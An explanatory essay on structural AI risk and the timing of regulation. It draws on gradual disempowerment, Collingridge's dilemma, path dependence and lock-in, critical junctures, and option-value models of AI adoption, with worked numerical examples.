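# When to act on structural AI risk: timing, path dependence and leverage points

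## What structural AI risk is, and why timing matters

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from how artificial intelligence (AI) reshapes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from any single misuse or malfunction. For example, thousands of employers might each replace staff with software, for sensible reasons, until income tax no longer pays for the government. This could happen even if every program worked as intended and nobody broke the law. The remedies are mostly rules and institutions that take years to build, so it matters when people start on them. They may regulate the wrong thing if they start too early, but if they wait too long, the people whose agreement they need may have strong reasons to refuse.

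### Misuse, accident and structure

The distinction comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically (for instance, to fake a video of a politician), and accidents, where systems behave in ways nobody intended (for instance, a self-driving car misreads the road). Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, and so to remedies that act on that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous tools, and punishment for offenders.

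Their counterexample was the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading of how the First World War began, interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which helped turn a crisis of defensive moves and uncertainty into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but on this reading they contributed to the war while working as designed and without anyone misusing them.

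One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine a single participant behaving better. If the forger stops, the fake video never appears. In a structural case, the risk stays about the same, because anyone in the same position faces the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than what set the snow moving.

AI and the structure around it influence each other. AI can change the structure. For example, if it helps a state locate hidden missiles and submarines, that state's rivals may doubt that their own nuclear forces would survive a first strike and may escalate sooner in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve AI. Structure can also produce what looks like a purely technical failure. After one of Uber's experimental cars hit and killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision software.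 Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had disabled the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

That crash belongs in both the accident and structural categories, as do many real harms. It is probably better to check for structural causes in every case than to treat structure as a third category for harms that don't fit the other two.

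When a risk has structural causes, one company or country acting alone often achieves little, because its competitors carry on. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore wanted work on shared norms and institutions to begin at once, during what they saw as a period of relative calm. Governments that wait until the danger is close will have to work out how to negotiate while also deciding what to agree on.

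### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme outcome of structural pressures. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. It requires neither an AI that rebels nor a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

The argument starts from the observation that markets, governments and cultures currently serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It is also, less visibly, because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to hold and pass on ideas. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed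 near 60% for over a century. Because these systems have never run without people, it is easy to overlook how much their dependence on people keeps them serving people's interests. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, that dependence shrinks, and people's deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike puts little pressure on a firm that can run without staff.

A state that depends on taxing its citizens' work loses revenue when they are ill, badly schooled or unwilling to comply, so even a cynical government has a reason to run decent schools and give taxpayers a say. If AI systems did most of the work and the state drew most of its revenue from the profits they generated, revenue would no longer fall when schools got worse. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by disregarding voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, countries that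 depend on outside income such as oil revenue. There the government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

The obvious remedy is to distribute the AI revenue to the population as income. That would meet households' basic needs, but it would also give the state economic leverage over its citizens, who previously held some over the state. People would then have to rely on politics rather than their economic role to protect their interests, and companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion.

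This argument is about incentives, and nobody has yet measured the effect. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. The argument also assumes that AI can replace people in nearly all cognitive work. If a large part of the economy still needs human labour, the dependence on people remains in proportion. The oil comparison is suggestive at best. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so taxation is not the only thing that sustains representation. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and AI could take over those jobs as well.

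In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so the statistic that most people would watch looks healthy until quite late. They also argue that people would be losing the means to correct the problem in the same years that the need to correct it became clear. They believe that intervention is still possible, but say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan.

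### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), long before modern AI. Early in a technology's life, people could steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

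Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the problems with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change was difficult. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument and explains that this difficulty comes from interdependence. Other technologies develop around the first one, so changing it means changing them too.

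Collingridge thought control was still possible even though prediction was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions they could easily correct, where they would discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake would do little damage, and they could undo that damage quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment as it develops.

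Croy found a problem with the advice. Keeping a decision correctable costs money, for monitoring and for spare options, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. That requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. In complete ignorance, there would be no reason to prefer the flexible path to any other. Croy argued that for most technologies we are not completely ignorant. The petrol car was truly new in 1908, but anyone assessing the electric car in 1990 could learn from most of a century of motoring.

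AI seems to fall between those two cars. Nobody has lived in an economy where machines do most of the thinking. But tax dependence, lobbying and the competitive pressure on firms not to be the only careful one are familiar, and people can reason about them before the full effects arrive. On this reading, Collingridge's dilemma describes two extremes, and most actual decisions fall between them.

Winner (1980) made a related point in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He wrote that people have "by far the greatest latitude of choice" when they first introduce a technique. After that, equipment, investment and habit fix the choice in place. He compared the introduction of a technique to the founding of a political order, and added that the people present have unequal power and unequal awareness of what they are deciding.

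Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, drew on Winner's remark to study six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The overwhelming majority of the 21 people who testified represented the technology industry. So even if there is wide latitude at the start, it may not be open to everyone.

Winner also states his claim a little too strongly. He wrote that the original flexibility "vanishes for all practical purposes" after the first commitments, but his own essay has counterexamples. For instance, engineers added electronic sorting to the Californian tomato harvester after developing its basic form, and this choice changed who gained from the machine.

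### Path dependence, lock-in, critical junctures and reversibility

Writers on these subjects use several words for the way choices harden, and the words are not interchangeable.

Path dependence is a process in which earlier events change how difficult or likely later options are. Winner describes some two hundred road bridges on Long Island, New York, many of them too low for a twelve-foot-tall bus to pass underneath. Winner, following a biographer, attributed this to the builder's class and racial prejudice, but whatever the motive, anyone who later wanted a bus route along those roads had to deal with the bridges first. Path dependence often comes from increasing returns, where each new adopter makes an option more attractive to the next, but it can also come from physical structures such as these bridges.

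Lock-in is strong path dependence. The most useful definition comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction is one of the paper's examples, since humanity has many possible futures before it and none afterwards. The uncertainty has to be in the world and not just a matter of what someone knows, because otherwise publishing a good forecast would count as lock-in. For the related idea of stability, *AGI and Lock-in* therefore refers to the odds that an extremely well-informed observer would give.

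This definition differs from the everyday one, under which something is locked in when nobody can change it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains why he prefers this definition. If rulers could change a policy but never will, the policy is locked in for all practical purposes, yet the everyday definition doesn't count it. A society can also be locked into a pattern that keeps moving, such as a cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill accepts that his preferred definition draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman were thinking of millions of years, but the definition works just as well for decades.

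A critical juncture is a short period in which more outcomes than usual are possible and the choice made has lasting effects. In 1787, after a few months of bargaining, delegates to the American constitutional convention gave every state two senators regardless of population, and the rule still stands.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how fully and how quickly people can undo a decision in practice, and on what they must spend or give up to do so. Reversing a decision may not reverse its effects, so it helps to assess the two separately. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines at his Chicago reaper works to get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company gave them up after three years, but by then the union was gone.

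### When action is cheap, when it is informed, and when it is possible

Debates about when to intervene usually mix three questions, which are when an intervention would be least expensive and disruptive, when it would be best informed, and when it would be politically possible. People who say "act early" are mostly thinking of the first, and people who say "it is too soon to regulate" are mostly thinking of the second. Collingridge's dilemma concerns these two. The third, which neither slogan addresses, depends on elections, organised interests and focusing events, the sudden visible harms that draw public attention to a problem.

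Winner's essay contains a case where the cheapest time to act, the knowledge of the problem and the political chance to fix it did not all come at once. For decades American buses, buildings and pavements shut many disabled people out of public life, more through neglect than through intention. Making a building accessible was cheapest while the architect was still drawing it. At least the people who could not get through the door knew about the problem all along, but the political chance came in the 1970s, when disabled Americans organised. By then the remedy meant redesigning and rebuilding what was already there. They still won changes, which shows that late reform can succeed, but the delay meant years of exclusion for them and construction costs for others.

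For the state funded by AI profits, the three moments could be even further apart. Rules that tie public revenue to public consent are probably easiest to adopt while wages still supply most of the tax, because few firms or agencies yet depend on AI revenue. The best evidence would come later, once some country had switched to relying on AI profits and others could see whether its government had become less responsive. The political opportunity is the hardest to predict. It might come after a wave of lay-offs, or it might close once a few AI companies supplied so much of the budget that no finance minister would risk offending them, in which case the evidence would arrive too late to act on.

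People can move these moments to some extent, and knowledge is probably the easiest to bring forward. Kulveit and colleagues propose that economists track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count the major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. A statistics office could start collecting these figures before anyone agrees how to respond to them, and stop if they prove useless.

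## How early choices become hard to undo

The case for passing rules before many firms and agencies depend on AI revenue assumes that this dependence reinforces itself once it starts. The economist Brian Arthur worked out when this kind of self-reinforcement happens in a very simple market, where newcomers choose between two technologies. His model can be worked through by hand, and with a few more assumptions it can be used to estimate how much is lost by waiting.

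### Arthur's model of adoption

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. But each side gets safer as more drivers use it, so once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. A dog running into the road on the first morning could decide which side wins. Nobody could predict the winner from what drivers wanted, and the winning side need not be the better one.

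In the formal version, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each user gets a fixed benefit from the technology they choose, plus a bonus for each person who adopted it earlier. The bonus might come from engineers who improve a machine as they learn from its users.

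A's lead, d, is the number of people who have chosen A so far minus the number who have chosen B. Someone who prefers B by g, and who gains s from each earlier adopter of the technology they choose, will pick A once s × d exceeds g. If s is 1, and g is 10 both for people who prefer A and for people who prefer B, everyone follows their own taste while the lead is between −10 and 10. The lead then goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. Once A's lead reaches 11, even someone who prefers B gains 11 from the lead and gives up only 10, so they pick A. Each new choice of A extends the lead, so everyone afterwards picks A too. B wins in the same way if it gets 11 ahead.

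If the first eleven people to arrive all happen to prefer A, A wins, even if the next thousand all prefer B. When A leads by x, its chance of winning is (x + 11)/22, so a lead of five gives it about 73%. (This assumes that anyone who is exactly indifferent follows their own taste.) Each arrival changes A's chance of winning by about 4.5 percentage points until the contest is decided, which takes 121 arrivals on average from a level start. Later arrivals have no effect on the outcome.

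Early luck matters this much only because returns increase. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns, because it gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. When returns diminish, newcomers tend to choose whichever option has fewer adopters, so the market in Arthur's model settles near an even split whatever the order of arrival, and timing matters little. Anyone arguing for acting early on some use of AI should first check whether each adopter makes it more attractive to the next.

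### What delay costs

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) noted that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily shift a locked-in market in the version of the model that economists usually cite. In the example, suppose that A leads by 30 when a regulator decides to rescue B, and that only people who prefer B arrive from then on. By choosing A, the first of them would gain 30 from its lead and give up 10, so the regulator must pay them 20 to choose B. A subsidy of 5 would not change their choice. Once that person has chosen B, the lead is 29 and the next one costs 19. The payments keep falling until the lead is back to 10, when people who prefer B choose it without being paid.

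The total is 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 units. For any starting lead L above 10, it is (L − 10)(L − 9)/2. If the regulator waits for thirty more people to choose A, the lead doubles to 60 and the total rises about sixfold, to 1,275 units, because there are more people to win over and the first ones each require more units.

The assumption that only people who prefer B arrive is generous to the regulator. If both types keep coming in equal numbers, the regulator also has to pay people who prefer A. It might then aim to put B five ahead, which would give B a 73% chance of winning.

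| A's lead when the regulator acts | Cost of cutting the lead to 10, if only people who prefer B arrive | Average cost of putting B five ahead, if both types arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 98 |
| 30 | 210 | 508 |
| 60 | 1,275 | 1,873 |

In the right-hand column, a regulator that acts at the start pays about 4% of what it would pay if it acted when the lead was 30.

These figures depend on assumptions that real markets often break. The example assumes that the regulator knows each newcomer's taste and pays exactly enough. If it had to offer everyone the same amount, the cost of 210 would rise to 400. The example also assumes that nobody can wait before choosing, that neither A nor B has an owner who can cut its price, and that people who chose A never replace it. Finally, it assumes that the bonus grows forever. If a lead of more than 30 brought no further benefit, the rescue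 at 60 would cost 810 rather than 1,275. Arthur pointed out that two technologies can share a market once their benefits level off. The factor of six is specific to this example, but the cost rises with delay in all these versions.

The arithmetic also rests on the assumption that B is worth rescuing, but neither technology is better in this example, since half the people prefer each. A regulator that spends 20 units at the start is choosing a winner when it knows least about the candidates, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. Arthur thought that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process towards it at the start, but he warned that it may be hard to tell what a technology will eventually be worth.

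### From markets to politics

Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that choices become hard to undo in this way at least as readily in politics as in markets. He reserves the term "path dependence" for processes that reinforce themselves, so the low bridges on Long Island would count only if they became harder to replace over time.

Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns. All four could affect a welfare ministry that hands its benefit claims to an AI system, even if the system is mediocre. The ministry spends money digitising its records and rewriting its procedures, and would have to spend more to start over (set-up costs). Its staff get better at working with the system and forget how to decide claims by hand (learning). Courts, banks and hospitals adapt their own software to it (coordination). Students who expect no jobs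 for caseworkers train for something else, so the ministry could not easily hire caseworkers if it wanted them back (adaptive expectations).

People who win power in politics can sometimes use it to widen their advantage, whereas people who adopt technology A in Arthur's market cannot outlaw B. A party that narrowly wins an election, for example, may be able to redraw the electoral districts, win the next election more comfortably and then change the rules again. Pierson counts this among his reasons for expecting more path dependence in politics, and firms or agencies that depend on AI could try the same thing. He also thinks that the forces that correct mistakes are weaker in politics. A badly run firm loses customers to its rivals, but a welfare ministry usually has no rivals. Politicians have little reason to care about benefits that arrive after they leave office, and many constitutions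 are designed to make change harder than inaction.

Pierson illustrates the general process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball drawn is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two-thirds, but the hundredth draw changes the share by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, and it could do so at almost any value.

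This pattern differs from Arthur's in when influence is lost. In the urn, influence declines from the first draw onwards, so a reformer loses a good deal by waiting even a little. In Arthur's market, each arrival has the same influence until the contest ends and none afterwards, so a reformer may lose nothing for a long time and then everything at once. Real institutions probably include both kinds, and it is hard to tell them apart from the inside.

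Pierson reasons from mechanisms and does not measure how often political choices become hard to reverse. Recent applications to AI have the same limitation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues that AI becomes infrastructure when other organisations arrange their work around it and cannot replace it without serious disruption. Governance, he argues, may respond too slowly to shape AI's path before that happens. He describes his propositions as conceptual rather than empirically validated. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) expects new path dependencies as AI agents write more software, because control over the means of producing software then becomes strategically important.

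### Recognising a critical juncture at the time

If influence can vanish suddenly, it would help to know when a critical juncture is under way. Historians usually apply the label afterwards, and they risk circular reasoning if they call a moment critical simply because lasting change followed it.

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, instead made contingency the test of a critical juncture. More than one outcome must have been possible, and the decisions of the people involved must have mattered more than usual. To show this, a historian reconstructs the options those people had, and asks whether they could realistically have chosen differently and what would have followed. By this test, a juncture can end without change if reform was possible but the decision-makers rejected it. Capoccia and Kelemen also doubted that Arthur's accumulation of small accidents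 is a good model for the founding of political institutions, because the founders often have a great deal of power and know that they are making a large choice.

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the usual constraints, and productive conditions determine the outcome while those constraints are loose. For instance, a war might discredit a government (permissive), and the strength of the parties that replace it might decide what constitution the country gets (productive).

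People can identify an open moment without hindsight, but they can only guess at how critical it is, because that depends on whether the result will last. Someone watching a legislature debate AI can check whether the usual vetoes have weakened, whether at least two different proposals have serious backers, and who can choose between them. To predict whether the result will last, they would have to look for Pierson's four mechanisms in each proposal, and their prediction could easily be wrong.

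### The case against lock-in

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned the layout, which led other manufacturers to copy it. The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in 1985. The encyclopaedia entry *Path Dependence* summarises the three conditions he blamed: the machine and the typist's training had to fit together, using a common technique brought increasing returns, and the investments were hard to reverse. David accepted a claim that typists who retrained on the rival layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s would recover the cost within ten days. If that was true, offices kept using the worse keyboard for decades when a cheap improvement was available.

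*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputes the claim that typists are stuck with QWERTY even though Dvorak's layout is better. It reports that the tests most favourable to Dvorak's layout came from the US Navy, where Dvorak himself was serving as an expert on efficient movement. In a 1956 government study, typists needed more than 25 days of retraining on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed, and then improved more slowly than a group who spent the same time practising on QWERTY. If the gain from switching was that small, staying with QWERTY was sensible.

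Their wider argument is that people use "path dependence" for three different claims. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish them by degree:

- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life.
- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
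- Third-degree path dependence means that the choice is bad and avoidable. Someone knew, or could have found out, about a feasible better option, and people still did not take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two kinds of path dependence are common. Only the third is a market failure, and they think it is rare. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B's payoff rises faster and overtakes A's after thirty adoptions. Arthur concluded that people would choose A and get stuck. But if people can see these payoffs and expect a large market, they have reason to choose B from the start. Even if they can't, B's owner can pay the early adopters and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis recast the example as two towns competing for a hundred firms. The landowner in town A could profitably spend up to 1,450 to attract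 them, and the landowner in town B up to 2,090, so B can outbid A. The bad outcome persists only if someone knows that B is better but fails to profit from it, while the adopters see only their own next payoff.

Liebowitz and Margolis also describe a case where an early lead did not last. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for about two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA launched a machine in the rival VHS format. It recorded for four hours, against two for Sony's improved model, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later restatement of the theory, still gives VHS as a case of lock-in to an inferior technology, but Liebowitz and Margolis argue that buyers chose it because they wanted longer tapes.

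A weakness in Arthur's theory is that nobody can measure the barrier in a real market. People can always say afterwards that a lead that collapsed was too small and one that survived was large enough. A defender of Arthur could argue that Sony's lead never reached the barrier, and may be right, but without a measurement the claim can't be checked.

Some arrangements that seemed locked in have been undone. In 1967, after years of preparation, the Swedish government moved all traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single Sunday morning. In 1886, railway companies across the American South moved their rails to almost the standard gauge within about two days. No driver or railway company would have gained by switching alone. The changes worked because the government in Sweden and an agreement among the railway companies moved everyone together. A new product can also end lock-in,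 as when DVDs replaced VHS.

Pierson replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that their remedies work only if somebody can own the better option and charge for it. Nobody can patent a fair electoral system and pay early voters to support it. Property rights and capital markets are themselves institutions, and a country has to build them before they can correct anything. Pierson also thinks an unavoidable mistake still matters for explaining how a country got where it is.

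The sceptics seem to have the better argument about consumer products, and the most famous example they attacked was weak. Pierson's reply about political institutions is convincing, but it shows only that one kind of correction is missing, not that bad institutions usually survive. Sweden's drivers could switch sides of the road because they had a working government to coordinate them. If the government's own independence from its citizens is what has become hard to undo, citizens may not be able to rely on it to coordinate a change, and AI systems that enforced the existing rules could block other ways of making one.

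Delay can make a path harder to leave even when the path is a good one, so this concern holds whoever is right about market failure. It is harder to show that a choice was a mistake than to show that it is difficult to reverse. Gradual disempowerment, if it happened, would not fit neatly into either the second or third degree of path dependence. The second requires that people did not know better, but they could not plead complete ignorance because Kulveit and colleagues have published the warning. The third requires a feasible alternative, and Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

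### Does path dependence make gradual disempowerment less likely?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses path dependence to argue against the gradual scenarios. He criticises the similar scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. He says both include the feedback that makes risks worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them.

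Path dependence is one of several mechanisms he expects to split the future into different paths. Developers decide early on whether to release a model for anyone to run, what data to train it on and which rules to build into it, and he thinks these decisions leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways because they start from different institutions.

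He is right that path dependence counts against any claim that one outcome was inevitable, since Arthur's market can end in two different ways from the same start. But path dependence is a poor source of the resistance he finds missing, because it is a kind of feedback that strengthens whichever option is ahead. Once a choice is made, this feedback rules out most of the outcomes that were possible before it.

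One of his own examples, the Gauge Act of 1846, shows the difficulty. He credits it with settling a "gauge war" between British railway companies, but by then the narrower gauge already had several times as much track as its rival, so Parliament may not have had a realistic alternative. On Capoccia and Kelemen's test, the juncture had perhaps already passed. Britain would also have had railways whichever gauge had won. Similarly, countries could end up with different AI companies, laws and degrees of openness, and all of them could still need their citizens less than before. These differences would count against Kulveit and colleagues only if they affected how much countries need their citizens. European employment law might have that effect, for example, if it kept so many people in paid work that governments still relied on income tax. Jedlička suggests that the European Union may be better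 placed to absorb job losses, but he does not extend the argument to the tax base.

His case for resistance is stronger where it rests on organised people. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 and demanded protective rules on AI, and he notes that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals who may be better able to organise than earlier generations. He also admits that the direct effects of the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, were often short-lived.

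Near the end of the paper he concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. How much the unrest could change would then depend on which choices had become hard to undo. If protesters stop the welfare ministry from buying its AI system, the caseworkers are still in their jobs. Forcing the ministry to give up the system ten years later would also mean finding and training new caseworkers, and persuading the courts, banks and hospitals to rebuild their software.

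## Waiting to learn or acting early

The welfare ministry could avoid these later costs by delaying the purchase until it knew more about the AI system, but claimants would go without the system's benefits in the meantime. Economists weigh this trade-off using option value, the value of keeping a choice open while learning more. Some writers use option value to argue for delaying AI and others to argue for delaying its regulation, so it helps to work out when the idea applies.

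### A choice that nobody can take back

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to build on wild land that nobody can restore afterwards. If people will soon know more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone keeps both options open. An analyst who compares only expected benefits misses this advantage and favours building too much. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis in the same year. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the reasoning to a firm that can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises.

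In all of this work, waiting has option value only if the action is hard to undo, its results are uncertain, and the decision-maker learns something by waiting. This value does not depend on risk aversion.

Suppose a government can allow wide use of an AI system now or wait one period, say five years. Wide use yields 10 units of benefit per period if the system is harmless. There is a 20% chance it is harmful, in which case wide use yields −60 in the second period, and by then nobody can withdraw the system. The government could also run a small pilot, which it can stop at any time.

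| Choice in period one | Yield in period one | Average yield in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy widely | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 | 6 |
| Wait, and the truth emerges meanwhile | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Wait, when the truth emerges only through use | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a reversible pilot that reveals the truth | 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 10 |

The third row is zero because the government knows no more in period two than it did in period one. Deploying then would still yield −4 on average, so it never deploys.

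If the truth does emerge, waiting beats deploying by 2. The government gives up a sure gain of 10 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing 60, which is an average loss of 12. If the chance of harm were below one in six, it would do better to deploy at once, even though it could never reverse the decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explained this in *Quasi-Option Value* to a critic who had confused option value with the overall case for waiting. Option value is never negative, but the benefits of acting now can outweigh it.

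There are also two ways to measure it. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the difference between what waiting is worth, 8, and what a government would think it was worth if it ignored the chance to learn, 0. That difference is 8. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is how much the government gains from being able to postpone. If it couldn't postpone, it would deploy and get 6. If it can, it gets 8, so the gain is 2. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures are equivalent, but they give the same number only if holding back would be the better choice even without learning. In this example, deploying would be better without learning, so a government that paid 8 for the right to wait would be paying too much.

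The figure of 8 assumes perfect research. Suppose instead that researchers detect only some harmful systems during the wait, and that the government deploys whenever they find nothing. Waiting is then better than deploying at once only if researchers detect more than five in six harmful systems. The pilot produces a small benefit while it runs, so it needs to detect only two in three.

Reversibility makes the largest difference. If the government could deploy widely, learn the truth from use, and withdraw a harmful system before it did damage, deploying now would be worth 18. If withdrawal works with probability r, deploying now is worth 6 + 12r, which is more than the pilot is worth if r is above one third. For a real system, r is hard to estimate.

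### Whether a pause teaches anything

The second and third rows of the table differ only in how people learn the truth. Fisher and Hanemann called the two cases independent and dependent learning. An oil company unsure whether there is oil off the Californian coast has to drill exploratory wells, so its learning depends on development. Someone who wants to know whether a forest contains medicinal plants can send biologists without cutting down the trees. Fisher and Hanemann thought that most environmental questions were like the forest. They added that when learning does require development, it matters how much. If a small amount reveals nearly everything, there is no need to do more until the results are in.

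*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), a working paper that preceded a 2024 journal article, models an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which the paper calls a disaster. Some of the sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others slowly at first, then faster.

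In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%. Half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back, and a disaster costs each of them between one and five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

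Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement calls for slower adoption. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so the possible loss also grows faster. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little of it. But this result holds only after a certain point. Their equation implies that the first sector should adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18. The faster technology should therefore start spreading earlier and finish later.

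Acemoglu and Lensman also expect firms to adopt AI too quickly, because firms bear only part of the damage. In the two-period example, a firm that bore half the harm would value deploying at 12 and waiting at 8, so it would deploy when society would prefer it to wait. They suggest taxes that differ by sector or, if those are impractical, keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

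All of this assumes that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology, an assumption they say they made mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, called this "lab learning" and compared it with the case where harm shows up only in use, and sooner the more people use the system.

If adoption is reversible, learning from use can make even a pessimist want to adopt quickly. For example, a system might gain 10 per period if it is safe and lose 14 if it is harmful, with even odds. Adopting it everywhere would lose 2 on average in the first period, but everyone would then know whether it was safe. They would keep it only if it was, which is worth 5 on average in the second period. Over the two periods, adopting would gain 3 on average, while pausing would gain nothing and leave the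 system's safety unknown.

In Gans's model, if adoption is irreversible, how much to adopt at first depends on what the planner already believes. Learning is most valuable when adoption is halfway to its maximum, because nobody learns anything without some adoption, and after full adoption there is none left to withhold. An optimist therefore has a reason to adopt less at first than they otherwise would, and a moderate pessimist has a reason to adopt some.

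*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a regulator who can limit the first release of an AI system. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator lets the developer test the system on a limited number of users, then either approves it for everyone or orders its withdrawal. A larger test is more likely to reveal a problem but exposes more people to it. Without regulation, developers would choose tests that are too large, because most of the harm falls on other people.

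Guerreiro and colleagues show that an ordinary tax on harm doesn't restrain a developer who is sure that its system is harmless, because that developer expects to pay nothing. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm the regulator expects. But to get the size of the test right, it would have to know what the developer believes, and developers could lower their tax bill by pretending to be pessimistic. The regulator can avoid this problem by controlling the test and the release directly. British financial regulators have run a scheme of this kind since 2015, and more than 50 other financial regulators have adopted the approach.

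| Model | What reveals the harm | Can users go back? | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | The passage of time | Not in some sectors | Start late and slowly, then speed up |
| Gans, reversible case | Use | Yes | Adopt widely at once, unless harm is too likely |
| Gans, irreversible case | Use | No | Adopt partially, unless the odds are very good or very bad |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited release | Yes | Test if uncertain, then approve or withdraw |

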